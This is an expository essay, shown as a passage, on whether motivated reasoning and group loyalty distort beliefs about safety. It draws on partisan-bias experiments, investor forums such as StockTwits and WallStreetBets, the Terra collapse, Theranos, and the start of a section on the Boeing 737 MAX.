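Each person again gave an estimate that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then judged whether a message about that estimate came from True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Because they thought either error was equally likely, the message gave them no reason to trust its source more or less, even if they had strong views on the subject.

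People nevertheless thought that messages favouring their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages favouring the other party. The standard error was 0.6 points, and the effect was significant for eight of the nine topics. It was larger among stronger partisans, and Thaler found it again with a new sample a year later. If people gave the average message a 50 percent chance of coming from True News, this gap would mean they treated a welcome message as evidence that its source was True News, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which is a modest distortion.

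One possible flaw is that people may misstate their midpoint. A Republican who privately expects a more pro-Republican answer than the one they give would have good reason to trust a message pointing that way. Thaler checked for such misstatements and concluded that they did not explain the results. The messages also led people to revise their estimates away from the average participant's more often than towards it, even though the messages contained no information about which way to move.

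Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, surveyed 2,000 Americans about issues such as climate change and racial bias in policing. For each issue, some participants said what they would think if a certain fact were true, while others learned that the fact was true and then gave their opinion. The first group said the fact would change their views, but the second group held much the same views as a control group that had not been told it.

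Poor prediction alone, with no motive involved, would not explain why the gap between people's predicted and actual reactions was largest for facts that did not suit their ideology. Lilley and Wheaton also gave the true fact to people who had already said how they would respond to it. These people were more likely to respond as they had said, but only on the exact question they had answered before. They were still just as biased on a closely related question, and after a week the bias had partly returned on the original question too.

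### Nanotechnology and nuclear power

Most of these experiments concern policies on which the political parties have long disagreed. A new technology is a different test because few people have an opinion about it. In 2009, Kahan and four colleagues published an experiment on nanotechnology (the engineering of materials at a near-atomic scale), which most Americans then knew little about. Some participants read a short, balanced account of its possible benefits and risks, and others read nothing.

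The researchers compared people with individualistic and hierarchical values, who tend to be relaxed about industrial risks, with people who put more weight on equality and collective responsibility. Among participants who read nothing, the two groups had similar views of nanotechnology. Among those who read the balanced account, the first group was much more likely than the second to think the benefits outweighed the risks. Since the researchers chose at random who read the account, reading it must have caused the division.

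It is less clear that people were protecting their place in a group, because neither side had an agreed position on nanotechnology to defend and nobody was likely to lose friends over it. Participants may instead have drawn on general beliefs about industry. Someone who thinks that companies often hide hazards has a reason to take the risks in a balanced account more seriously, while someone who thinks that regulators exaggerate hazards has a reason to take them less seriously. On that reading, the experiment shows that balanced information can divide people with different prior beliefs about similar technologies.

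The same study produced evidence of self-selection. In earlier polls, people who had heard more about nanotechnology were more favourable towards it, so some researchers expected support to grow as the public learned more. In the experiment, learning about nanotechnology did not make people more favourable overall. The well-informed people in the polls had probably sought out the subject because they already liked technology.

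Later evidence on new technologies is partly consistent with this. In experiments on carbon nanotubes and genetically modified food that James Druckman and Toby Bolsen published in 2011, people interpreted new facts in a biased way once they had formed an opinion. But Americans did not later divide over nanotechnology as they have over climate change. Kahan and colleagues stress that very few factual questions become symbols of group identity, and they name antibiotics and mobile phone radiation among those that have not. An experiment in which people split after reading two paragraphs is therefore a poor guide to whether the public will split.

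Nuclear power did become a symbol of group identity. Kahan and colleagues cite surveys in which the people who understood science best were the most divided about nuclear power. *Pro‐Science Beliefs* describes similar patterns for stem cell research, the big bang and evolution. These surveys don't show that people with more knowledge reason with more bias, since those people may also have read more of what their own side publishes. That explanation deserves more weight after the failed replications of the numeracy experiment.

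An experiment on nuclear waste came closer to testing how people judge evidence. In 2011 Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman reported that people were more willing to accept a highly qualified scientist as an expert when the scientist's view of the risk was common among people who shared their values. This could help explain why both sides think most scientists agree with them. But unlike Thaler's design, the experiment can't separate the effect of motive from the effect of prior belief.

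In 1991 the psychologist Scott Plous reported another experiment, this one on near misses, which are often the only evidence available about rare disasters. Supporters and opponents of nuclear technology read the same descriptions of breakdowns that had not led to catastrophe. Supporters noticed that the safeguards had worked, while opponents noticed that something had gone wrong in the first place. Both are right, because the chance of a disaster depends on how often faults occur and how often the safeguards fail to contain them. A near miss shows that faults happen and that safeguards can contain them, so someone who had expected frequent faults can reasonably feel safer, while someone who had thought faults were almost impossible can reasonably feel less safe.

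Recent work in Germany suggests that both values and group loyalty affect how people judge evidence. In *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether factual claims about climate and energy, or about migration and security, were true. One true claim, that an electric vehicle takes more energy to produce than one with a combustion engine, suits the German right better than the left. The researchers measured bias by comparing each person's accuracy when the correct answer suited the left with their accuracy when it suited the right.

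In the main study of 1,359 people, bias was distinct from education and political knowledge, and people who were biased on one subject tended to be biased on the other. This bias reflected people's values as well as their party identity, which are easier to tell apart in Germany than in a two-party country. The test does not isolate motive, because people may have heard more of the facts that suit their side. But it does not support the idea that better-educated people are immune to this bias.

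### From political parties to products

Researchers have studied loyalty to a company or product much less, and they have mostly measured how much people like a brand rather than how safe they think it is. The closest evidence comes from experiments published by Shirley Cheng, Tiffany Barnett White and Lan Nguyen Chaplin in 2012. After reading bad news about a brand, people who felt it was part of who they were reported lower self-esteem but still rated the brand highly. If they had first done an unrelated exercise that made them feel better about themselves, they lowered their ratings as much as other people did.

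The exercise gave participants no information about the brand, so prior beliefs about its quality can't easily explain why their ratings changed. They seem to have been protecting themselves more than the brand. A devoted owner or a proud engineer could plausibly resist bad news about a product's safety for the same reason, but misjudging a dangerous product can be fatal, while rating a brand carries no risk.

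The political experiments suggest that any such bias would be modest, at roughly 8 or 9 points in the best studies, and weaker where safety figures are easy to read. They also suggest that technical skill would neither remove it nor make it worse. These estimates are rough at best, because the social consequences of dissent vary so much. Most customers can change brands without losing a friend, but an employee whose colleagues, reputation and career all depend on one company may risk more by disagreeing than most voters do.

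Thaler's method could measure the bias directly. Researchers could ask Tesla owners and non-owners for a crash rate they think is equally likely to be too high or too low, then send them a message saying the true rate is lower or higher. If owners trusted the message more when it said the rate was lower, and non-owners did not, neither prior beliefs nor better knowledge of the car could explain the difference. Owners also have money in their cars, so the researchers would need to compare owners who identify strongly with the brand to owners who paid as much but feel no attachment to it.

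## What investor communities do to their members' beliefs

Investors who hold the same shares or tokens often gather online, where they have both money and friendships at stake. These groups may make their members overconfident, or they may only attract people who are already overconfident. One way to tell is to follow the same people over time, and the best attempt to do this used data from a social network for investors.

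### Choosing whom to hear

StockTwits users can mark a message about a stock as bullish, meaning they expect the price to rise, or bearish, meaning they expect it to fall. Cookson, Engelberg and Mullins (2021), in *Echo Chambers*, analysed 33 million messages that nearly 400,000 users posted between 2013 and 2020. They counted someone as a bull on a stock if at least 90 percent of that person's messages about it that day were bullish. They then checked the declared views of the users that person began to follow. Over the next 50 days, every 100 bullish declarations led to about 37 new follows of bulls, while every 100 bearish declarations led to about 8 new follows of bulls. Bears likewise preferred to follow bears.

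As a result, a bull saw 62 more bullish messages and 24 fewer bearish ones than a bear did over the same 50 days. About 95 percent of the opinions in a bull's newsfeed were bullish, compared with 65 percent in a bear's. Bulls post most of the messages on the site, so bears still saw mostly views they disagreed with.

Some people are optimistic about everything, which could partly explain why investors prefer to follow users who agree with them. When Cookson and colleagues compared the same person's bullish and bearish declarations about the same stock at different times, the preference was still about half as strong. Users who said they had also traded the stock were two to three times as likely to follow like-minded people as users who only stated an opinion. The preference nearly doubled around earnings announcements, when new facts should have brought bulls and bears closer together. Professionals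 had the same preference, but it was weaker.

The owner in an earlier example became 90 percent confident by dismissing unwelcome reports. A one-sided newsfeed can have a similar effect on people who read every message fairly. Suppose five independent reports each double the odds that a product is safe, and five others each halve them. If someone starts at 50 percent and sees all the favourable reports but only one unfavourable report, they will end at 94 percent unless they allow for what they haven't seen. If the five favourable reports are copies of one, that report and the unfavourable one cancel out and the correct answer is 50 percent, but a reader who counts the copies separately will still reach 94 percent.

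StockTwits users who surrounded themselves with people who agreed with them repeated their original view on nearly twice as many days over the following weeks. But Cookson and colleagues acknowledge that causation could run in either direction, because people with stronger convictions may choose more one-sided sources.

The site doesn't record trades, so the researchers looked at share prices after each post. Over a five-day period, after adjusting for movements in the whole market, stocks returned 1.9 percentage points less following bullish posts than following bearish ones. The shortfall was 2.3 points when the user's recent newsfeed had been entirely one-sided and about 1.4 points when it had been evenly mixed. This gap of about 0.9 points barely changed when the researchers accounted for users' experience.

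Cookson and colleagues argue that a taste for optimism can't be the whole explanation, because bears also seek out agreement. But a bear who has sold a stock short may welcome a bearish message as much as a bull welcomes a bullish one.

### Showing the group what you own

In January 2021, members of the Reddit forum WallStreetBets helped drive up the share price of GameStop, a video game retailer whose shares several hedge funds had sold short. The rising price forced short sellers to buy shares to limit their losses, which pushed the price higher. One fund, Melvin Capital, lost 53 percent of its investments.

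Members of WallStreetBets prove their commitment in public. Anyone who labels a post "YOLO", for "you only live once", must have at least $10,000 in options or $25,000 in shares at risk, and moderators can permanently ban people who misuse important labels. In *From Reddit to Wall Street*, Lucchini, Aiello and colleagues (2021) counted 36,128 YOLO posts and screenshots of trading accounts, shared by about 30,000 users in ten weeks. The daily number rose tenfold on the day GameStop's price first jumped, and kept growing for eleven days while the price made no further gains, so members were not simply celebrating profits. According to *The dynamics of the Reddit collective action* (2024), the holdings that users posted came to at least 1 percent of GameStop's market value on average.

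These screenshots are good evidence of sincere belief, but they may also make it harder for members to change their minds. Someone who has shown the whole forum a $25,000 holding has a reputation to protect as well as money. The forum's slang adds to the pressure: members who hold their shares through turbulent times have "diamond hands", and those who sell at the first loss have "paper hands". These terms make selling seem like a weakness of character, although it may be the right response to bad news.

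Lucchini and colleagues measured the group's sense of identity by how often members wrote "we" instead of "I". It peaked twice, first after the short seller Citron Research predicted the price would fall, and again when the price was rising fastest. The researchers think this shared identity may have sustained members' commitment but probably didn't create it. Their method measures belonging, not belief, and new members were arriving throughout.

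GameStop is a poor model for beliefs about safety in one respect. Drivers' trust in a car's brakes doesn't make them work better, but if enough people believe a share price will rise and buy the shares, it does rise, at least for a while. GameStop's price then fell sharply in the first two days of February, and members on the edge of the forum's discussions had mostly committed themselves only in the last phase.

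### When criticism becomes "FUD"

Members of investor forums often dismiss criticism as "FUD", short for fear, uncertainty and doubt. In doing so, they accuse the critic of spreading alarm on purpose, which moves the discussion from whether the criticism is true to why the critic made it.

Suspicion of critics is sometimes reasonable. The engineer in an earlier example was 90 percent sure that an unfavourable report came from a short seller, so was right to lose only one point of confidence in the product, falling to 89 percent. But if ten such reports appeared independently, the engineer's confidence should fall to about 82 percent, because some of the critics may well be honest. A person who is certain that every critic is hostile would stay at 90 percent however many reports appeared. Once a group treats criticism as proof of hostility, a more serious warning only makes its author look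 more hostile. To be consistent, members would have to be just as suspicious of praise from fellow holders, who profit when others are optimistic.

Members used the word "we" more after Citron's prediction, which fits the idea that criticism draws a group together. But Citron had also called GameStop's buyers "suckers at this poker game", so members may have been reacting to the insult rather than the forecast.

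Criticism can also disappear because critics give up. Lawrence Fossi, a money manager who wrote sceptical articles about Tesla under a pseudonym, stopped in 2018 after Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, phoned his employer and threatened to sue him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The crowd-sourced, social media swarm that is betting Tesla will crash* (2019). Readers who never see such articles may take their absence as a good sign.

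### The fall of Terra

Of these cases, the collapse of the cryptocurrency network Terra in May 2022 comes closest to involving a safety claim. Its developer, Terraform Labs, sold a stablecoin called UST, a digital token meant to always be worth one dollar. Terraform's co-founder, Do Kwon, told buyers that an automatic mechanism would maintain that price. Buyers had to judge whether a design would prevent a rare disaster, as buyers of a new car do.

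The mechanism depended on a second token, LUNA, whose price could move freely. Anyone could exchange one UST for a dollar's worth of newly created LUNA, or the reverse. If UST fell to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, exchange it for a dollar's worth of LUNA, sell the LUNA and make 2 cents. The exchange destroyed the UST, and the smaller supply was supposed to push its price back up. But this worked only while people wanted LUNA. Exchanging a million UST created 20,000 LUNA when LUNA cost $50, but two million when it cost 50 cents. If many people exchanged their UST at once, the new LUNA would lower LUNA's price, so each further exchange would create even more of it.

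Many people held UST for the interest. Anchor, a lending service on the Terra network, paid depositors about 19.5 percent a year in early 2022, when comparable services paid 2 or 3 percent. *Anatomy of a Run* (Liu, Makarov and Schoar, 2023) shows that Anchor never earned enough from borrowers to cover this. Terraform subsidized the difference, and by April 2022 its subsidies had reached $6 million a day.

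UST had already failed once, in May 2021, when it fell below 92 cents and then recovered. Kwon credited the mechanism. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Crypto-Enabled Fraudster Sentenced For Orchestrating $40 Billion Fraud* (2025), he had secretly arranged for a trading firm to buy large amounts of UST. Suppose a holder was 50 percent confident that the mechanism was sound, and thought that a sound mechanism would recover from such a fall 90 percent of the time and an unsound one 30 percent. Seeing the recovery should have raised the holder's confidence to 75 percent. But if the secret purchases would have rescued UST whether or not the mechanism was sound, the recovery was no evidence of soundness, and holders could reason well and still be misled.

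Kwon also discouraged questions. DL News reported that when the economist Frances Coppola criticised UST's design, he replied, "I don't debate the poor on Twitter". He later pleaded guilty to fraud and received a 15-year prison sentence. He knew that the mechanism had failed in 2021 and hid the failure, so his public confidence fits the view that insiders see dangers and do not speak, but that view does not explain his customers' behaviour.

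The final run began on 7 May 2022, when two large accounts withdrew nearly 400 million UST from Anchor. Transactions on the network are public, so anyone could have seen the withdrawals. Liu and colleagues used these records to compare how large and small investors behaved. Accounts with more than 10 million UST in Anchor had withdrawn almost everything by the end of 12 May. Those with 1,000 to 10,000 UST began withdrawing almost two days later than the largest accounts and still had about half their money there. Accounts with less than 1,000 UST kept adding deposits, on average, until 10 May. Meanwhile, Kwon reassured holders on Twitter with the words "Deploying more capital — steady lads", which Baker McKenzie's *The Rise and Fall of Do Kwon and the UST Stablecoin* (2025) calls a meme of "hubris and denial".

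The largest accounts lost 26 percent of their value on average and the smallest lost 76 percent. Among accounts of similar size, those that had traded on several exchanges or moved money between networks generally lost less. Harald Uhlig, an economist who modelled the crash, found that most holders didn't get out until the exchange mechanism was rather likely to collapse completely.

People who added deposits were clearly not hiding private doubts. UST stayed close to a dollar until the evening of 9 May, and a week's interest was less than 0.4 percent. Depositing before that evening made sense only for someone who put the chance of losing everything that week below 0.4 percent, or who hadn't noticed the run. After the price fell to 75 cents, buying UST could also be a gamble, which would make money on average if the chance of a return to a dollar was above 75 percent.

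Liu and colleagues think that many small investors could not interpret the information in time, or found it too much effort to try. This supports the view that knowledge explains much of the difference between people. But older accounts lost more than newer ones of the same size, so experience with Terra did not protect people. The researchers suggest that long-standing holders may have been more committed to the network, or may have learned to trust it after surviving the 2021 fall.

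The records don't show which holders belonged to Terra's online community or what they read there, so they can't show that the community made anyone more confident. Most people who used Anchor did so on the day they joined the network, which suggests that they joined to earn interest rather than to be part of a community.

### Tesla's supporters and its short sellers

There are organised communities on both sides of the debate about Tesla. In February 2024, after a judge cancelled a pay package for Musk, small investors began a social media campaign to defend it. In four days, 5,821 shareholders with more than $4 billion in shares signed a letter to the board, according to Teslarati's *Over 5.8k Tesla investors representing $4.1 billion are speaking out* (2024). Tesla then ran its own campaign before the shareholder vote that June, with a website, outreach to popular fans and factory tours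 for a few of those who voted.

Musk said that about 90 percent of the retail investors who had voted were in favour of his $56 billion pay package. That figure may not reflect unusual devotion, because small investors usually back management. A specialist in shareholder votes called such support "about normal" in *Tesla turns to Musk's small shareholder fans to back $56 billion payday* (Cyprus Mail, 2024). The effort to get people to vote was unusual, however. Supporters also differed in their views. Omar Qazi, a fan with 475,000 followers, gave the package only a 50 percent chance and said that many investors were upset about politics, sales and the share price.

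In 2025 Tesla shareholders approved a new pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion. Goodwin (2026) argues in *Tesla's vote wasn't about pay* that they exercised independent judgement, since they did not follow the firms that advise shareholders how to vote. Supporting Musk's pay is weak evidence of what a shareholder thinks about the cars, because the shareholder might just fear that he would leave. Future votes may be even weaker evidence, because in September 2026 regulators cleared a Tesla programme that automatically votes retail investors' shares with the board, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board*.

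The short sellers gather under the tag $TslaQ, where the Q stands for bankruptcy. In 2019, when investors had sold short almost 28 percent of Tesla's tradable shares, members tracked cargo ships, analysed the company's bonds and photographed car parks from the air. They concluded that Tesla could not sell its cars. Tesla replied that the full car parks were distribution points.

For some people, belief or loyalty came before the investment. One supporter told the Los Angeles Times (2020) that she bought her first shares to support Tesla against short sellers, "because I love the company". A short seller known as Machine Planet followed the sceptics' research for two months before betting against Tesla. He said he was neutral about Musk at first, but by 2019 he also wanted justice because "this guy attacks us". His hostility seems to have grown after he joined the sceptics. These are two people's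 own accounts, but they suggest that a community can both attract believers and strengthen their feelings.

Each side profits if it can persuade other investors, so neither is a neutral judge of the other's evidence.

### In defence of these communities

Investor groups also do useful research. WallStreetBets requires posts labelled "due diligence" to be long and to cite sources. One member bought GameStop shares in 2019, well before the crowd. The Tesla short sellers noticed rows of idle delivery trailers shortly before the company reported a sharp fall in deliveries. Ross Gerber, a fund manager who owned Tesla shares, said he went out of his way to read what the short sellers wrote because he wanted to hear the worst. He was impressed by much of their research but thought hatred of Musk weakened it.

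A group can collect accurate facts and still draw too strong a conclusion from them. The short sellers were right about that quarter but wrong about bankruptcy. Tesla's share price, adjusted for splits, rose nearly tenfold between April 2019 and June 2024.

A famous success is also weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks. If 20 forums each back a different stock with a 10 percent chance of soaring, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will be right, and that is the forum everyone will hear about.

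### From prices to physical safety

Almost all of this evidence is about prices, so applying it to physical safety is an inference. An investor can expect a company's shares to rise and still think its product is dangerous. Tesla's supporters and short sellers have argued at least as much about sales and pay as about the safety of its software.

Investor communities could affect beliefs about safety more strongly than beliefs about stocks. Cookson and colleagues found that when a stock moved against users, they became less likely to follow more people who shared their view of it. Share prices give investors that kind of feedback every day, but the owners of a product with a rare and deadly fault may see no sign of it for years. After Terra first failed, its holders had a year of reassurance before it failed for the last time.

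A community's influence on its members' beliefs could also be weaker among people who drive the car, because they learn things from driving it that they couldn't learn from a forum, and they have their own lives to protect. Researchers could test this by surveying people before and after they join an owners' or investors' group, along with similar people who never join.

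## Theranos's investors, directors and laboratory staff

Investors in the blood-testing company Theranos saw its machine only in demonstrations that the company arranged, while laboratory staff ran the machine every day. Court records describe what both groups saw and did, so the case allows a comparison between people with different stakes and different evidence.

### How Theranos tested blood

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and later ran it with Ramesh Balwani, her partner at the time. They told investors that a machine the size of a desktop computer could run the full range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. In September 2013 Theranos began testing customers of the pharmacy chain Walgreens, and by 2015 it had raised more than $700 million.

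Theranos's own machine, the Edison, performed only about 12 of the 200 or more tests the company offered, according to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's *Complaint* (2018) against Holmes. Staff ran another 50 to 60 tests on other manufacturers' machines, which they had modified to accept small samples. For the remaining tests, more than 100, they used ordinary equipment or sent the blood to outside laboratories. The miniLab, a newer device that Holmes showed to investors, never tested a patient's blood.

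Theranos hid its use of other companies' machines. The *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025) of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes demonstrations in which guests gave blood beside a Theranos device. The device ran a "null protocol" while staff secretly tested some of the samples on other companies' machines. The SEC's *Complaint* (2018) against Balwani alleges that he told laboratory staff to use code names for the outside machines so that other employees would not know about them.

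| Group | Stake when they judged | Main evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy families | None until they invested | Holmes's documents and demonstrations | Invested |
| Walgreens | $140 million and a public launch | How often customers needed a needle in the arm | Cut back its plans |
| Drug companies | Little | Their own technical reviews | Ended the relationship |
| Laboratory staff | Jobs | Daily results from the machine | Some warned managers and resigned |
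| Directors | Reputation and, for some, shares or fees | Mostly what Holmes told them | Mostly supported her |

### What investors checked

Holmes sent investors reports that praised her technology and carried the logos of Pfizer and other drug companies. She admitted at trial that she had added the logos herself. Lisa Peterson, who helped manage the DeVos family's fortune, testified that the Pfizer report was "very relevant to our decision", as Courthouse News reported. Her boss committed $100 million "on the spot".

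Peterson's team hired no scientists to review the documents and did not visit a Walgreens store that offered the tests, according to *Theranos FOMO kept the DeVos family from doing its investment homework* (2021). Peterson told the court that if they had probed the Walgreens partnership too deeply, "we wouldn't be invited back to invest", Bloomberg News reported. She also admitted to a fear of missing out. An investor can choose not to look closely for these reasons without holding a distorted belief about what they have seen.

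According to Bloomberg, Peterson testified that Holmes sought out very rich families because larger investment firms might have pressed her to sell shares to the public. Many of the people she approached relied on advisers with no medical training. One of the most important advisers was Daniel Mosley, an estate lawyer. His client Henry Kissinger, a Theranos director, asked him to vet the company. Mosley then helped to arrange $370 million of investment from four families, according to BloombergQuint's *Holmes Met Ultra-Rich Backers Through Kissinger’s Lawyer*. He had written that the Pfizer report was the most extensive evidence for the technology's reliability.

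A commentary in Fortune (2016) argues that people often assume respected backers have already done the checking. Suppose a family starts 50 percent confident, then learns of the Pfizer report, the Walgreens contract and Mosley's $6 million investment. If each independently tripled the odds that the technology worked, the family should become 96 percent confident. But Walgreens had also received the reports. Its finance chief testified that the reports impressed the company and that it missed a typo in a drug company's name (Fortune, 2021). All three endorsements therefore rested at least partly on the same forgeries.

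The families owned no Theranos shares when they made these judgements, so a financial stake can't explain why they first believed Holmes. It is a more plausible influence on Chris Lucas, a venture capitalist whose uncle chaired the board. He invested about $1.5 million in 2006 and another $5.4 million in 2013, although he testified that there was "not a lot of transparency", according to Business Insider's *Elizabeth Holmes trial Week 9 recap* (2021). But he too had received false information, and the Walgreens launch gave him reason to think the company had matured.

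### Specialists who asked for data

Expertise did not always protect investors. In January 2014, PFM, a fund that specialises in health care, sent Holmes and Balwani two pages of questions about what the technology could do. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023), which gives the prosecution's account of the trial, quotes the testimony of PFM's managing partner: "The answer was that there were no limitations". The partner also tried the service at Walgreens, where staff took blood from his arm instead of his finger. Holmes and Balwani falsely told him that a Theranos device had still run the test. PFM invested and lost $96 million.

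Bill Maris, who led Google's venture capital fund, told Business Insider in 2015 that one of its life-science investors had gone to Walgreens for a test and been asked for a full sample from a vein. The fund did not invest, whereas PFM had noticed the same discrepancy but accepted the company's explanation. In *Bad Blood* (2018), the journalist John Carreyrou describes an earlier meeting with MedVenture Associates, a medical technology investor, which ended badly when Holmes could not answer the partners' technical questions.

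Drug companies had the expertise to judge Theranos and little reason to want it to succeed. By 2009 Pfizer had found a Theranos report "not believable", and Schering-Plough considered Holmes "cagey", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office. The companies did not publish these opinions, but an investor who called Pfizer about the report attributed to it would probably have learned that the report was forged.

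Walgreens became more sceptical even though it had a large stake. Theranos kept promising that fewer than 10 percent of customers would need a conventional blood draw, but the figure never fell below 40 percent. Walgreens may not have known why, but the gap was hard to dismiss. In August 2014 it cut its target for the following year from 500 stores to 200.

Scientists without access to the machine could still see that Theranos had published almost no data. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for his work on unreliable research, made this objection in the medical journal JAMA in February 2015. Eleftherios Diamandis, a clinical chemist in Toronto, questioned the company's claims in a laboratory medicine journal the same year. Companies sometimes keep working inventions secret, so the lack of publications was only weak evidence that the machine didn't work, but it left outsiders with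 little basis for confidence that it did.

### What laboratory staff saw

Erika Cheung joined the laboratory in October 2013, straight from university. Before testing patients' blood, she ran samples with known values through the Edison to check that its results fell within an acceptable range. She testified that about one check in four failed. Federal inspectors later found a similar rate in the company's records, with 29 percent of the Edison's checks in October 2014 out of range (Fortune, 2016).

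Failures this frequent could quickly change the mind of someone who trusted the machine. Suppose a sound machine fails 5 percent of its checks and an unsound one fails 25 percent. The unsound machine is then about 90 times as likely to fail exactly 5 of 20 independent checks. After that result, someone who had been 90 percent confident that the Edison was sound should be only about 9 percent confident. Wishful thinking can influence this kind of judgement much less than a judgement about a rare disaster.

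Adam Rosendorff, a doctor who directed the laboratory from April 2013, told Holmes and Balwani about his concerns. He resigned in November 2014, having concluded that management cared "more about PR and fundraising than about patient care". Several scientists had resigned before the Walgreens launch because they did not want unreliable devices testing real patients. Theranos's tests did endanger patients, wrongly indicating that one woman was miscarrying and that another had HIV.

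The laboratory employees who objected all had a stake in Theranos's success, at least through their jobs, but they recognised the problem with its tests long before most outsiders. The knowledge view predicts this of insiders who see private data about a dangerous product. Other laboratory workers may have seen the same failures and explained them away. The trial would mostly have missed them, because it mainly featured people who had objected.

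Tyler Shultz, a colleague of Cheung's and the grandson of the director George Shultz, took similar concerns to Holmes in early 2014. He and Cheung left that spring. The DeVos family and Mosley invested about six months later without having heard their warnings. The public did not learn of them until October 2015, when Carreyrou exposed the company in the Wall Street Journal.

In May 2015 Balwani named Cheung, Shultz and Rosendorff as the journalist's likely sources, and Holmes tried to silence them by threatening lawsuits. Shultz told the Journal in 2016 that his parents had spent more than $400,000 on his legal fees. The silence view therefore explains why what the staff knew took so long to reach investors and the public, although some employees had spoken up inside the company from the start.

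### What the directors believed

The board included two former secretaries of state, Kissinger and George Shultz, and the retired general James Mattis. Holmes was telling investors that the military had used the Edison on the battlefield. Mattis knew that it had not, but he could have exposed the lie only if he had known that she was telling it. He had put about $85,000 of his own money into the company, which suggests that he believed in it.

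David Boies had a clearer conflict of interest. Good Morning America reported that he served on Theranos's board while his law firm worked for the company. He therefore had a duty to oversee one of his firm's important clients.

George Shultz heard the most direct warning, from his grandson Tyler. Tyler later recalled his grandfather saying that Theranos could not convince him that Tyler was stupid but could convince him that Tyler was wrong. In 2015 Tyler went to his grandfather's house to discuss the matter and found two of the company's lawyers waiting with papers, which he refused to sign. After the company collapsed, George Shultz said that Tyler had made him proud.

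Of everyone in the case, George Shultz comes closest to holding a motivated belief, though his private reasoning is not on record. He had shares, a reputation and a friendship with Holmes to protect, and he had every reason to think that his grandson Tyler was honest. He could have asked for an independent test in which volunteers gave blood to both Theranos and an ordinary laboratory, but he relied on the people Tyler had accused. He may have trusted them innocently, since he was not a scientist, Tyler was a recent graduate, and a company with large partners was telling him that Tyler had misunderstood.

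Holmes's control of Theranos gave the directors less reason to investigate. From early 2014 she held more than 99 percent of the shareholders' votes, so a director who lost faith in her could resign or go public but could not outvote her. Critics also left the board. Carreyrou writes that Avie Tevanian, a former Apple executive, questioned the company's delays and forecasts as a director in 2007 and left that year. His departure would have made the board more trusting on average, even if no other director had changed their mind.

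### Whether Holmes believed her own claims

At her trial, Holmes said she had believed the technology worked. The best evidence for her sincerity is that, according to the SEC, she never sold any of her Theranos shares. A founder who expected the company to collapse would have had good reason to sell. But she might have kept her shares anyway, because Theranos was private and a sale by its founder could have alarmed the investors she needed.

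Elizabeth Holmes can't have been sincerely mistaken about everything. She had put the drug companies' logos on the reports herself. In October 2015 she said on live television that Theranos's own device could run every test the company offered, when the device was running none of them. Balwani texted her that he was worried about a similar comment.

In 2016 a new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, told Elizabeth Holmes that the Edison seemed to have performed badly "from the very beginning". It had even produced results for women on a prostate test that should only detect something in men. Holmes blamed poor laboratory practice instead of the machine. Her answer is hard to interpret because she would have said the same thing whether she sincerely believed in the machine or was lying about it.

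The most plausible reading is that Holmes lied about what Theranos's technology could already do while hoping, perhaps sincerely, that it would do it one day. That hope might have made the lies feel temporary to her, but patients were already receiving the company's test results.

### The verdicts

The jury convicted Holmes of four counts of defrauding investors or conspiring to do so. It acquitted her of the charges concerning patients and could not agree on three other investor charges. A separate jury convicted Balwani on all 12 counts. The judge sentenced Holmes to 11 years and 3 months in prison and Balwani to 12 years and 11 months, and ordered them to pay $452 million in restitution. The appeals court upheld the convictions, sentences and restitution in 2025, and the Supreme Court has declined to hear Balwani's appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction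 Challenge*.

Holmes asked the Trump administration to shorten her sentence, ABC News reported in January (*Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence*, 2026). By September she had approval to move to a halfway house in August 2027, according to Faheid's *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* (2026).

### Learning from a case chosen because it failed

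Theranos is famous because it failed, so it can't show how often people who believe in a company are wrong. Suppose directors dismiss staff warnings at 900 of 1,000 start-ups, and that one start-up in ten fails whether or not its directors listen. Dismissing warnings makes no difference in this example, but someone who studies only the 100 failures will find that directors dismissed warnings at 90 of them, and could easily conclude that this caused the failures.

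Hindsight can also make the sceptics look more perceptive than they may have been. Venture capital funds turn down most of the companies they consider, so declining to invest in Theranos is weak evidence of unusual insight. Employees also sometimes warn that a product won't work when it later does, but few people write books about those warnings.

Comparing groups within the case is more useful, because the laboratory staff, drug companies and investors were all judging the same technology. But to measure how often insiders are overconfident, researchers would need to choose a group of companies before anyone knew which would fail, record what staff, directors and investors believed, and then follow every company.

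## Boeing and the 737 MAX

The fault that killed 346 people on Boeing's 737 MAX appeared only when a sensor broke, and most flights went normally. The engineers who built the plane therefore had no warning like the one at Theranos, where laboratory staff saw the Edison fail about one check in four.

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which Republican members called "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The internal documents the report quotes are therefore stronger evidence than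 its judgements about motives.

### A system that relied on one sensor

The MAX was the fourth generation of a jet that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines sat differently from those on the previous model, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A sensor on the fuselage measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

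The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push down the nose of a plane that was flying normally. Pilots could reverse the movement, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released their switches and run for up to ten seconds at a time. To stop it for good, they had to cut the electrical power to the stabilizer.

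Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a fault within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or their pilots.

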